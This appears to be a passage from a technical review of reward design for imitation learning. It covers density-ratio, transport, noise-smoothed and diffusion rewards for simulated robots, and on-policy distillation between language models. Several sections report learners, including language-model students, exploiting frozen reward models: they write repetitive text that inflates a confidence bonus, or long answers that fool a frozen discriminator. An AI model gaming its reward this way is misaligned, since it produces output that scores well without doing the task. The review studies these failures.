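A wider squashing function would give a useful signal at larger gaps. Replacing 15 with 150 raises the slope at a gap of 10 to about 0.36 and still keeps f between −6 and 6. But it also cuts the slope at a gap of 3 from 1.1 to 0.12, so the learner would get a weaker signal when it came close to the demonstrations. One could narrow the function during training, or keep the original function and use a warm start to bring the learner close enough to get a signal from it.

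### Using only the demonstrator's density

Estimating q is difficult partly because it keeps changing. Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, avoid this by splitting the objective differently:

−KL(q‖p) = E_q(log p) + H(q)

H(q) is the entropy of the learner's state-action pairs, which measures how widely they spread. Neural Density Imitation first fits a density model p to the demonstrations, then uses log p as a fixed reward, so the reward model doesn't have to be updated as the learner changes. Because H(q) is hard to calculate, the learner instead maximises a lower bound on it, which combines the randomness of the learner's actions with a measure of how well each state predicts the next.

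With one demonstration, the version with an energy-based model, whose density doesn't need to sum to 1, reached between 97 and 109 per cent of the expert's return on five robots. A version with an autoregressive model did well on four but reached only 13 per cent on Ant. The researchers found that the learner had settled on false peaks in the model's density. This is the error described above for separately trained flows, and it does the same harm with only one model.

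Freund and colleagues' test of the demonstrator's density alone scored −0.051, which seems to contradict these results. Kim and colleagues had found that the learner still performed well when they gave almost no weight to the part of the bound about successive states, though it imitated the expert less faithfully. But Freund and colleagues had no access to the earlier method's code and used a different density model. They also report that Neural Density Imitation needs about ten times as much practice as CFIL, so they may have stopped training their version too early.

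Chang, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2022), in *IL-flOw*, also use a single fixed density. Their flow models the demonstrator's next state given the current one, so it doesn't need recorded actions. They point out that a flow's values far from the demonstrations are largely uncontrolled, and add varying amounts of noise to the training data to widen the region where the reward is useful. With 10 demonstrations, the learner averaged 4,066 on Walker2d, where the expert scored 4,370 and the best competing method 1,859. On HalfCheetah, it needed 20 demonstrations to match the expert. Each average comes from only three runs.

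### Later tests and alternatives

CFIL did less well in an independent test. Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024) ran it on the same five robots in *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*. They used one demonstration and 3 million steps of practice, compared with 320,000 steps in the original paper. The table shows each set of results as a share of the expert's score.

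| Robot | Original paper | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Humanoid | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Ant | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| Walker2d | 0.85 | 0.39 |

The later figures may overstate the method's performance, because the researchers used the true task reward to pick the best saved policy from each run. Their demonstrators also scored higher than those in some earlier papers, which they say may explain some of the differences. Results on Ant varied widely between runs. On HalfCheetah, training sometimes broke down because the program produced invalid numerical values, so squashing had not made the method fully stable.

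Adding a behaviour-cloning loss raised the Walker2d score from 2,402 to 6,286, slightly above the expert's 6,123. This suggests that the reward was usable there, but the learner needed help reaching the region where it was informative. The combination was still unstable and produced invalid numbers on every robot. On a task where a robot hand opens a door, CFIL usually failed completely.

Chiang and colleagues did better with a method that also rewards the learner for reaching states from which it can get to a demonstrated state in one step. They identify these states with a classifier trained on the learner's own experience, which provides millions of examples instead of one demonstration. The method matched the expert on all five robots and always opened the door. However, the additional reward covers only states close to the demonstrations, and the researchers suggest extending it to states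 several steps away.

Most later work estimates the ratio directly with a classifier. *OLLIE* (2024) argues that dividing two separately estimated densities works badly because their errors accumulate, and *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (2024) makes the same argument for text. *DexDICE* (2026) likewise rejects direct density estimation in high-dimensional spaces. A classifier trains on both datasets at once, but when the learner is far from the demonstrations, the problem of the perfect discriminator returns.

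There are few direct comparisons with coupled flows. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) also learns from a single trajectory without actions, and it is compared with 14 other methods on simulated robots, but not with CFIL. *FM-IRL* (2025) builds its reward with flow matching, a newer way to train generative models.

Distributions that barely overlap are hard to compare even with better density models. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) tracks the log ratio step by step as a flow model turns noise into data, which avoids calculating each density separately. When the two distributions have little or no overlap, the method has to evaluate at least one model along paths that model would never generate. According to the paper, the estimates can then become numerically unstable, particularly in many dimensions.

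## Distance-based and noise-smoothed rewards

A distance-based reward measures how far the learner's behaviour is from the demonstrations, without using density ratios. Noise smoothing still compares densities, but it spreads both distributions out until they overlap. In principle, either approach gives the reward a nonzero gradient however far away the learner starts.

### The cost of moving a distribution

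Suppose one distribution is a set of piles of earth and the other is a set of holes. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance over which one must carry the earth to fill the holes:

W(p, q) = min over plans of E(‖x − y‖)

A plan matches each point x of p with a point y of q and must use up all the probability on both sides.

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, give an example with two parallel lines. The demonstrator's points lie on a vertical line, and the learner's points lie on an identical line to one side. The Wasserstein distance equals the gap between the lines, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at log 2 until the lines coincide.

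The distance also has a second form, which provides a reward:

W(p, q) = max over f of [ E_p(f) − E_q(f) ]

Here f can be any function whose slope stays between −1 and 1. With this limit, f maximizes the difference between the two averages only if it rises all the way from the learner to the demonstrator. For the two bell curves with means 0 and 10, the best function is f(x) = −x, which has the same slope everywhere. When Arjovsky and colleagues trained networks on two bell curves, the discriminator went flat, while the network with a limited slope learned nearly a straight line.

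Wasserstein GAN crudely approximates a limit on the slope of f by keeping every weight in the network between −0.01 and 0.01. Imitation methods that use this form of the distance must also keep retraining f as the learner changes, just as they would retrain a discriminator.

### A transport reward for each step

*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (PWIL; Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) avoids training a second network by working with the transport plan directly. The best plan depends on the whole attempt, so it can't be calculated until the attempt is over. PWIL uses a greedy plan instead. At each step, it matches the learner's state-action pair with the nearest demonstrated pair that still has unused weight, then uses up that weight.

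The greedy plan may have a larger total distance than the best plan. Suppose the demonstrated states are 0 and 3, and the learner visits 2 and then 4. The greedy plan matches 2 with 3 and then has to match 4 with 0, for a total of 5. The best plan matches 2 with 0 and 4 with 3, for a total of 3. The greedy total is therefore an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance, and in the paper's experiments it was close to the true value.

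Limiting how often each demonstrated state-action pair can count toward the reward makes the learner reproduce the whole demonstration. When Dadashi and colleagues removed this limit, the learner could earn a high reward by staying near a few demonstrated pairs, and performance fell sharply on three of the robots.

The main experiments used six simulated robots and kept only every twentieth step of most demonstrations. PWIL's final performance was better than Discriminator-Actor-Critic's on four robots, about equal on Walker2d and worse on Reacher. With one demonstration, PWIL scored over 7,000 on Humanoid, which means the robot ran, whereas standing is enough to score 5,000. Discriminator-Actor-Critic learned faster on three robots but needed more tuning.

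The researchers filled the replay buffer with demonstrated pairs before training began, and performance on Walker2d and Ant was considerably worse without them. These results therefore don't show that the distance alone can guide a learner that starts far from the demonstrations.

### The distance and the exponential

PWIL measures distance in units of the demonstrator's standard deviation for each variable. Plain Euclidean distance, which lets variables with large values dominate, made the results much worse on every robot except Hopper. Even a well-scaled distance can be misleading. If it includes only joint angles, a robot lying on its back and moving its legs correctly is at distance zero from one that walks.

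Images have no obvious distance measure, so one has to be learned. In a door-opening task, Dadashi and colleagues trained a network to align the frames of 25 human demonstrations, then measured distance between the network's outputs. The simulated hand learned to open the door consistently. A discriminator learns what matters during training. Lin and colleagues argue that this is an advantage over a fixed Euclidean distance, which ignores the shape of the data. They also warn that the model being trained can exploit a fixed network that measures distance.

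The other weakness comes from the last step of the calculation. On the simulated robots, PWIL turns the distance into the reward

r = 5 · exp(−5m)

where m is the typical difference per variable, in standard deviations.

| Difference m | Reward | Gain from moving 0.1 closer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.000002 | 0.000001 |

At m = 3, the distance still changes as the learner moves, but the exponential makes the change in reward almost zero. One reason to use an exponential is that it keeps the reward positive, so the learner has no incentive to end the episode early. A reward such as 5/(1 + m) is also positive, and at m = 3 it still increases by about 0.03 for the same move.

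### A test from a distant start

Most papers on these rewards start practice from demonstrated states, which hides the problem the rewards are meant to solve. *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a transport reward on a simulated humanoid robot, both from demonstrated states and from a fixed standing pose far from the demonstrated walk. It compares this reward with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a widely used discriminator method (Peng and colleagues, 2021). AMP's discriminator compares short stretches of movement without using actions, and it keeps training as the learner changes.

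Zou and colleagues' method repeats four steps:

1. Let 1,024 copies of the robot practise for 32 steps and record the last ten frames of movement at each step.
2. Calculate a transport plan from these movements to the demonstrated ones.
3. Train a network to score movements. It learns the transport score and its slope at the learner's own movements, and also learns to rise along the straight lines that join them to their demonstrated matches.
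4. Subtract the median score, divide by the spread of the learner's scores, and pass the result through an S-shaped function.

Step 4 keeps the rewards spread out even when all the learner's scores are low, though it also magnifies errors in the scores. The table gives the robot's forward speed in metres per second after 50 million steps of practice.

| Reward | From demonstrated states | From the fixed pose |
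|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.727 | 0.338 |
| Without training along the lines | 0.571 | 0.147 |
| Also without training on slopes | 0.776 | 0.047 |
| AMP | 0.478 | 0.000 |
| Distance to an averaged target | 0.000 | 0.000 |

When the robot started in demonstrated states, the simplest version of the score worked as well as the full one. When it started in the fixed pose, it needed a score that also rose correctly in states it had not yet reached. The robot trained with AMP never fell in the tests, but it stood still. The robot trained with the full method walked, but it fell in 129 of 1,024 tests.

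The last row shows how a transport reward can fail. This reward averages the demonstrated frames that match the learner's movement and rewards closeness to that average. The transport plan matched each movement with many moments of the walk, so forward and backward leg swings cancelled out and the average lost about 90 per cent of its leg speed.

This is the most direct evidence that a transport reward can help a distant learner, but it comes from one training run per method on one recorded walk. Zou and colleagues did not compare their method with PWIL, and they caution that a flat discriminator may not be the only reason AMP failed.

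### Adding noise

Noise smoothing adds random numbers to both the demonstrator's and the learner's behaviour before comparing them. In the example of two bell curves 10 apart, adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 to both makes each curve about ten times wider and raises D at the learner's mean from 2 × 10⁻²² to 0.38.

The table shows how the amount of noise affects GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D). The slopes are absolute values, taken at the learner's mean.

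| Standard deviation of the noise | D at a gap of 10 | Reward slope at a gap of 10 | Reward slope at a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 0.49 | 0.005 | 0.0006 |

A learner far from the demonstrations needs a lot of noise, but too much makes the two distributions hard to tell apart and flattens the reward again. A learner that is already close does best with no noise. Rescaling the reward can enlarge a small slope, but it enlarges the discriminator's errors by the same factor.

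Heavy noise can also move the peak of the reward. Suppose the demonstrator passes an obstacle one metre to the left or one metre to the right. Once the noise has a standard deviation above one metre, the two routes merge into a single peak where the obstacle is. It therefore makes sense to start with a lot of noise and reduce it as the learner improves.

### Denoising score matching

A noise-smoothed reward doesn't need a discriminator. The gradient of a distribution's log density, called its score, points towards more probable behaviour, and a network can learn it from noisy copies of the demonstrations. This is denoising score matching. The program takes a demonstrated point x, adds noise with standard deviation σ to get x′, and trains the network to output

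(x − x′)/σ²

This vector points from the noisy copy back to the original. If the original is 0, the noisy copy is 3 and σ is 2, the target is −0.75. Many originals could have produced the same noisy copy, so the network learns the average of their targets, which is the score of the blurred distribution. Unlike a density model trained only on the demonstrations, this network also gets training data away from them, as far out as the noise reaches.

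Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR), the method of Diwan and colleagues, applies this to recordings of human movement. Its network outputs a single number, the energy, whose gradient has to match the target. Energy usually falls as behaviour becomes more probable, but the researchers reverse the sign so that it can serve as a reward. The method works as follows:

1. Collect pairs of successive states from the recordings. The method doesn't need actions.
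2. Train the energy network on noisy copies of these pairs, using 50 noise levels from 20 down to 0.01.
3. Freeze the network and start practice with the reward for the highest noise level.
4. When the learner's average return has risen by a set percentage, move to the next lower noise level. If it has fallen by that percentage, move back up.

Unlike a discriminator's reward, this one stays fixed between switches.

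This reward is very similar to a distance because the network doesn't take the noise level σ as an input, but outputs one number for each pair of states, which the program then divides by σ. In a space with d dimensions, noise typically moves a point about σ√d away, so the target has a length of about √d/σ. To match that target at every noise level, the network's output before division must have a slope of about √d at every distance. Around a single demonstrated point, the output therefore falls almost linearly with distance, as far out as the noise reaches.

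In NEAR, moving down one noise level multiplies the energy by about 1.17 without changing its shape. The program then subtracts a recent average from the reward and applies tanh, which is steepest around the learner's current performance. Unlike PWIL's exponential reward, NEAR's reward therefore doesn't go flat far from the demonstrations.

### Results against Adversarial Motion Priors

Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with AMP on six kinds of human movement, with five training runs for each. The table shows the average error in body-part positions, in metres, after aligning the timing of the movements.

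| Movement | Recorded clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The methods were about equal on the movements with many clips, but NEAR was clearly worse on those with only one clip. Diwan and colleagues explain that NEAR has to model the whole distribution of the demonstrations, whereas a discriminator only has to distinguish the demonstrations from the learner's movements. NEAR's results on the mummy walk also varied much more between runs. On a measure of smoothness, NEAR was closer to the human recordings for four of the six movements. It also did better when the character had to walk or run to a target in the recorded style.

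Lowering the noise during training made little difference to walking, where the error was 0.51 with the changing noise level and 0.49 with a fixed level of about 9.2. The error for running was the same either way. For the crane pose, in which the character balances on one leg, the changing level reduced the error from 1.38 to 0.94, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers added a reward for staying upright. These small effects aren't surprising, since switching noise levels mostly rescales the reward.

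Late switches often caused a sudden drop in return. Diwan and colleagues think that a fixed percentage improvement doesn't always bring the learner close enough for the next noise level. They suggest smaller steps, or keeping the old reward for movements that the new one doesn't cover.

The comparison doesn't show which method is better for a learner that starts far from the demonstrations. Every attempt started from a demonstrated state and ended when the character fell, so the learner always began where both rewards gave a useful signal.

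AMP did well even though its discriminator could easily become perfect. Diwan and colleagues paused AMP's learner at three points in training and retrained the discriminator against it. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100 per cent within 75 updates, and its scores for the learner's movements dropped to nearly zero. In normal training the learner keeps changing, which may prevent this, but the researchers regard the question as open.

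### Diffusion models as rewards

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to predict the noise added to data. If a model trained on demonstrations accurately predicts the noise added to the learner's behaviour, that behaviour probably resembles the demonstrations. The prediction error can therefore serve as a penalty.

However, *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) warns that a learner can exploit a frozen model by finding states with low error that look nothing like the demonstrations. It therefore trains the diffusion model as a discriminator, on both the demonstrator's and the learner's behaviour. DiffAIL, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe, also replaces the discriminator with a diffusion model and outperformed GAIL with and without recorded actions.

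A related method, DRAIL, calculates the model's error twice, once with the label "demonstrator" and once with the label "learner", and converts the difference into D. According to *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025), DRAIL's rewards are more robust and less prone to overfitting than an ordinary discriminator's. But DRAIL uses D in GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), which still goes flat if the model becomes very confident.

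Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusing States and Matching Scores*, train two diffusion models without a discriminator. They train one on the demonstrator's states before practice and retrain the other on the learner's states in every round. The penalty for a state is the demonstrator model's error minus the learner model's error. The subtraction removes the error that both models make because some noise is impossible to predict. For the two bell curves, with ideal models, the penalty falls in a straight line as x moves towards the demonstrator, so it has no flat region. Their program also rescales the penalties in each batch to a standard deviation of 0.1.

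With five demonstrations and no recorded actions, this method, SMILING, beat Discriminator-Actor-Critic on five of six simulated tasks. On the sixth, in which a humanoid had to sit down, neither reached the demonstrator's level, but SMILING learned faster. Discriminator-Actor-Critic learned faster at first on a running task, then became unstable. DiffAIL broke down numerically on all four humanoid tasks. SMILING's main drawback is that it has to refit the learner's model throughout training.

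*SMP* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the diffusion model frozen so that one model can provide the reward for many tasks. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes this reward as an exponential of the prediction errors at a few fixed noise levels, so the reward can also go flat if the errors are large relative to its scale.

Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *FMP*, give the learner a target close to what it is already doing. Their program takes the last 0.2 seconds of the robot's movement, partly covers it with noise, and has a frozen generative model remove the noise. This produces a similar but more natural movement, and the reward rises as the robot's movement gets closer to it. This reward is also an exponential, but the program divides the error by its average early in training, so the scale suits the learner's starting point.

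Cheng and colleagues compared their method with SMP and AMP on a simulated humanoid robot. They measured how much the robot's movements differed from human recordings, on a scale where 1 is the difference between samples of the recordings. When the robot had to reach a goal, AMP scored 1.91, their method 5.42 and SMP 5.84. Without an imitation reward, the score was 233. When they froze AMP's discriminator and reused it for a new learner, AMP's score rose from 1.91 to 316. The discriminator had learned to recognise the first learner's mistakes, so its scores did not help it judge the new learner's. The frozen generative models worked on both tasks tested.

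In tennis, the robot received a task reward only around the moment of contact with the ball. It hit 8 per cent of balls without an imitation reward and no more than 7 per cent with one that did not take the ball into account. When the researchers also gave the reward models the point, direction and time of the planned hit, the rates rose to 59 per cent with AMP, 80 per cent with SMP and 81 per cent with their own method. AMP's movements were still the closest to the recordings.

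These robots also began each attempt from natural movements generated by the frozen model. When Cheng and colleagues separately tested their model on other kinds of movement, it removed jitter almost completely, but its targets for falling robots were still well outside the recorded movements.

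## Students and teachers that are both language models

Recordings show what a demonstrator did but contain no scores for anything else, so every demonstration reward so far has involved an estimate. A demonstrator that is a language model, however, can give an exact probability to any text. In on-policy distillation, the learner (the student) writes an answer, and the demonstrator (the teacher) gives a probability for each token in it. Training then brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

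Many developers now use this method late in training. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 as examples, and *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) adds DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3.

### A reward for every token

If p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's, the reward for token number t of an answer y to the prompt x is

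r_t = log p(y_t | x, y_<t) − log q(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_<t is the text the student has written so far. This is the log density ratio again, but with both densities known, so raising the average reward still lowers the reverse KL divergence.

Suppose the prompt is to add 17 and 28 and then double the result, and the student writes "44 then 88". The right answer is 45, then 90.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
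|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| then | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| 88 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |

A reward for the final answer would be 0 and wouldn't show which token was wrong. The token rewards put nearly all of the penalty on 44.

This reward is almost never flat. It can be the same for every possible next token only if the student and teacher have identical distributions, because each set of probabilities must sum to 1. A student far from its teacher gets large penalties, which still give it a learning signal.

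The last row shows a different problem, which is that the student earns a positive reward for a wrong answer. Each reward depends on the text before the token, and here the student wrote that text. Given that text, the teacher assigns 88 a high probability because 88 is twice 44.

### Text the teacher would not have written

On unfamiliar text, the teacher may confidently continue a mistake, as with 88, or it may spread its probability over many tokens.

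Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tested what happens when mistakes dominate the training data. The student was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the teacher was a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. They trained the student on 904 mathematics problems that it often failed. The student's divergence from the teacher kept falling, but its accuracy also fell in all eight configurations they counted. They suspect that the teacher was continuing the student's errors. When they showed the untrained student a worked solution to problems it didn't reliably solve, its accuracy rose by 27 points, so it could use correct information when given it.

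The eight-out-of-eight result is weaker evidence than it appears. Most of the scores come from the same 30 competition problems, one configuration had no teacher, and three runs of another changed accuracy by −20, −6.7 and 0 points. However, a programming error is unlikely, because the same program raised a smaller student's score on easier problems from 43.6 to 48.2 per cent.

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, measured how a teacher's guidance gets worse as the student's text gets longer. The student was R1-Distill-1.5B, one of a series of models that DeepSeek trained on answers from its R1 reasoning model, and the teacher was the 32-billion-parameter model in that series. They cut off the student's answers at various lengths and let the teacher finish them. A curve fitted to the teacher's accuracy falls from 75 per cent for short openings to 41 per cent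 for very long ones, with its midpoint at about 7,400 tokens. After on-policy distillation, the midpoint was about 7,000 tokens and the lower level was 23 per cent. The teacher's confidence in its most likely next token also fell, but stayed much higher on text the teacher had written itself.

If the teacher gives every token a similar probability, log p hardly varies, and the differences in reward come from −log q. This term is largest for the tokens to which the student gives the lowest probability, so training would make the student more random. Li and colleagues saw something like this with answers of up to 15,000 tokens. The student's choices became more random first at the end of its answers, then closer to the beginning as training continued. Liu and colleagues argue that the remaining signal reinforces the student's existing habits, which is the opposite of what the formula implies.

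The mismatch was much smaller when the two models shared a base model. Liu and colleagues compared the log-probabilities that teacher and student gave to the student's tokens. The two sets stayed closely correlated when the teacher was the student's own base model after further reinforcement learning. When the base models differed, the correlation was much looser from the start, and the student often chose tokens to which the teacher gave low probability. Liu and colleagues classed all their main pairs as having different base models, even those that combine two sizes of R1-Distill. They didn't report the test of finishing the student's answers for a pair with a shared base model, so it is unclear how far the teacher's guidance decays for such pairs.

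The proposed remedy, the lookahead reward, adds a bonus for tokens after which the teacher is confident about the next token. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter student's average accuracy on three years of the AIME mathematics competition when trained with different limits on answer length.

| Length limit in tokens | On-policy distillation | With the lookahead reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 36.4% | 33.9% |
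| 9,000 | 37.2% | 38.8% |
| 16,000 | 37.4% | 38.6% |
| 39,000 | 35.1% | 39.3% |

The bonus helps only with longer answers, where guidance has had time to decay. Most of the differences are small for a test with 30 problems a year. The student can also easily exploit the teacher's confidence. When Liu and colleagues made the bonus ten times larger, the student wrote repetitive text that made the teacher confident but didn't solve the problems.

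### Token overlap and stronger teachers

Li and colleagues use token overlap to measure how closely two models match. At each position in the student's answers, they list each model's k most likely next tokens and calculate the share that appears in both lists. If 40 of the student's top 64 tokens are also in the teacher's top 64, the overlap is 62.5 per cent.

Their clearest comparison used R1-Distill-1.5B as the student with two different teachers: JustRL-1.5B, which is the student itself after further reinforcement learning, and R1-Distill-7B, which scored slightly higher. Distillation from JustRL closed more than 80 per cent of the gap to the teacher, while distillation from the 7B model brought no improvement. The overlap between the student's and teacher's top 16 tokens rose from 72 to 91 per cent with JustRL but hardly changed with the 7B model.

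The shared tokens held 97 to 99 per cent of both models' probability, so the models' predictions were much more similar than one would expect from an overlap of 72 per cent. Even so, if 2 per cent of a student's tokens fall outside the shared set, a 5,000-token answer contains about 100 of them. Training on the shared tokens alone worked as well as training on all the student's top tokens, so distillation mostly adjusts probabilities among tokens that are already likely under both models.

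A well-matched teacher isn't enough if it has nothing new to teach the student. Li and colleagues also trained JustRL as the student, with its own earlier version, R1-Distill-1.5B, as the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell to about the same level with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, although that teacher scored higher than the student had before this training. The two teachers evidently gave almost the same guidance on the student's text.

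*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) found that the strongest of four teachers was the least effective. The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without instruction training. The teachers were the instruction-trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and a version of each trained further with GRPO. With the strongest teacher, the 4B GRPO model, the student stayed near 2 per cent on AIME 2025 during training.

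The final results show a much smaller difference. Across seven mathematics tests, the 4B GRPO teacher averaged 65.4 and its student 26.7, while the 1.7B GRPO teacher averaged 50.2 and its student 28.1. With extreme token rewards clipped, as in the training curves, the two students scored 13.5 and 13.7 per cent on AIME 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a score near 2 per cent. When the student was the instruction-trained Qwen3-1.7B, the stronger teacher produced better results, by an average of one point across four competitions. So a large gap between teacher and student may cancel the advantage of a stronger teacher, but these results don't show that it does much harm.

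### Fresh or stored answers

On-policy distillation has the student write new answers throughout training. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler method, in which the student answers each prompt once before training, the teacher scores those answers once, and the student trains on the stored answers. The reward formula is the same and still uses the student's current probabilities, so the two methods differ only in the text the student trains on.

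The comparison of the methods covered 17 pairs of models, with sizes from 1.5 billion to 235 billion parameters. Stored answers did better in 14 pairs. The table shows some of these pairs and gives the lead of stored answers in percentage points, averaged over all of training.

| Student | Teacher | Token overlap | Lead of stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 62.5% | 7.09 |
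| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 63.4% | 5.85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | 1.35 |
| R1-Distill-7B | Light-R1-14B | 72.0% | −0.30 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | 79.7% | −1.36 |
| R1-Distill-7B | Polaris-7B | 86.8% | −0.68 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | Its mathematics expert | 89.3% | 0.09 |

The correlation between overlap and this lead is −0.73, so overlap accounts for about half of the variation in the lead. Some of this correlation may be due to model family, because all the Qwen3 students had overlaps of 70 per cent or less and nearly all the others had higher overlaps.

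Late in training, fresh answers were 7 to 113 per cent longer than the stored ones in 15 of the 16 pairs measured. In the other pair, R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL, fresh answers got shorter and had their largest lead. In one example, the student had to find the hundreds digit of 1 + 12 + 123 + … + 123,456,789. The untrained student answered correctly in 5,688 tokens. After 201 steps of on-policy distillation, the student worked out the right digit, then kept questioning it until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens without giving an answer.

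Stored answers have to come from the student, and the student has to be reasonably good. When Zhao and colleagues used stored answers from the teacher instead, the results were worse for both student-teacher pairs they tried. When the student was a base model, its first answers were too weak, and fresh answers worked better.

### Mismatch, length or a misleading reward

Wang and colleagues blame a reward that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. They subtract the average reward per token for incorrect answers from the average for correct ones. The difference stayed negative for the 4B GRPO teacher, so wrong answers received more reward per token. But it also started negative for the 1.7B GRPO teacher, which gave the best final results, and became positive only later. The measure depends on the student's answers as well as the teacher, so its rise may be an effect of learning rather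 than the cause.

Li and colleagues' two teachers provide a better test because they taught the same student. A random correct answer had a higher average reward than a random wrong one 75 per cent of the time with the 7B teacher, which failed, and 73 per cent of the time with JustRL, which succeeded. A student can therefore learn nothing from a reward even when it tends to be higher for correct answers. Li and colleagues suggest that the 7B teacher's token rewards pushed the student in different directions and cancelled out, but they didn't test this. The teacher may also have had little to teach. The loss in the failed run was small from the start, and the experiments with JustRL as the student suggest that the two R1-Distill models behave almost identically on such text.

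Longer answers do harm mainly when the student and teacher are mismatched. When Zhao and colleagues raised the length limit for fresh answers, accuracy fell for a student and teacher with low overlap but not for a pair with high overlap. They also trained on only the first quarter of each stored answer, using more answers to keep the number of tokens the same. Learning was slower and final accuracy was lower than with complete answers, so the later parts of an answer can be useful.

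Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to combine the skills of three specialist teachers in multi-step tasks such as online shopping, varying only the teachers' size. With teachers of the student's own size, on-policy distillation recovered 97 per cent of their gains and supervised fine-tuning 98 per cent. With 8-billion-parameter teachers, the figures were 73 and 99 per cent. The student could evidently learn the larger teachers' skills, so the difficulty lay in learning them from scores on its own text. But with the larger teachers, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on other tasks by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for on-policy distillation.

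A mismatched student seems to drift into text on which the teacher gives poor guidance, and longer answers let it drift further. This explanation fits the results best. The comparison of fresh and stored answers supports it most directly, because it keeps the student, teacher, prompts and reward formula the same. Drift doesn't explain why R1-Distill-7B failed as a teacher, which seems more likely to be because it had nothing new to teach the student.

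### Teachers with hidden probabilities

Companies that sell access to a model often provide only the text it generates. The student can still learn to imitate that text through supervised training or from a reward supplied by a discriminator. If a discriminator is used, the reward can again be flat or arbitrary.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, use a copy of the student as the discriminator, with an extra output that gives a whole answer one score, s. For each prompt, the discriminator minimises

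−log σ( s(teacher's answer) − s(student's answer) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The student trains with GRPO, using s as its reward. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, proved that the ideal score is log(p/q) plus a constant for each prompt, provided that both models give every answer a positive probability.

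The ideal score varies across the student's outputs, but as with other discriminators, training may not find it when the student and teacher are easy to tell apart. GRPO's rescaling can then turn arbitrary differences between the student's scores into full-sized updates.

Ye and colleagues reduced this risk with a warm start. They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts. For one pass through the data, the student learned to predict these answers while the discriminator learned to distinguish them from the student's own answers. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a chat test graded by GPT-4o.

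| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 49.2 |
| Full method | 50.8 |
| Without the student's warm start | 49.7 |
| Without the discriminator's warm start | 49.0 |

Ye and colleagues found that the student did worse without a warm start, which they attribute to the discriminator easily telling the student from the teacher early in training. The student still improved, but it was already a capable chat model, so a base model would be a harder test.

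The discriminator also has to keep training. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were unlike the teacher's. But a discriminator that trains only on the latest answers may stop detecting earlier faults. Ma and colleagues therefore take half of each discriminator batch from earlier stages of training, which improved results by 1 to 2 points. Mixing in earlier answers also makes the reward react less to a temporary change in the student. Suppose the teacher gives a good type of answer 80 per cent of the time and the current student gives it 20 per cent of the time, with a bad type making up the rest. The ideal scores for the two types differ by 2.77. If earlier students gave each type half the time, including their answers reduces the difference to 2.01.

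A discriminator may also learn to recognise style instead of quality. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by counting the student's answers as good examples when they reach the same result as the expert's. Its bad examples are the student's other answers and expert answers with errors added. If the student never reaches the expert's result, all its answers are bad examples, and only the altered expert answers discourage the discriminator from relying on style.

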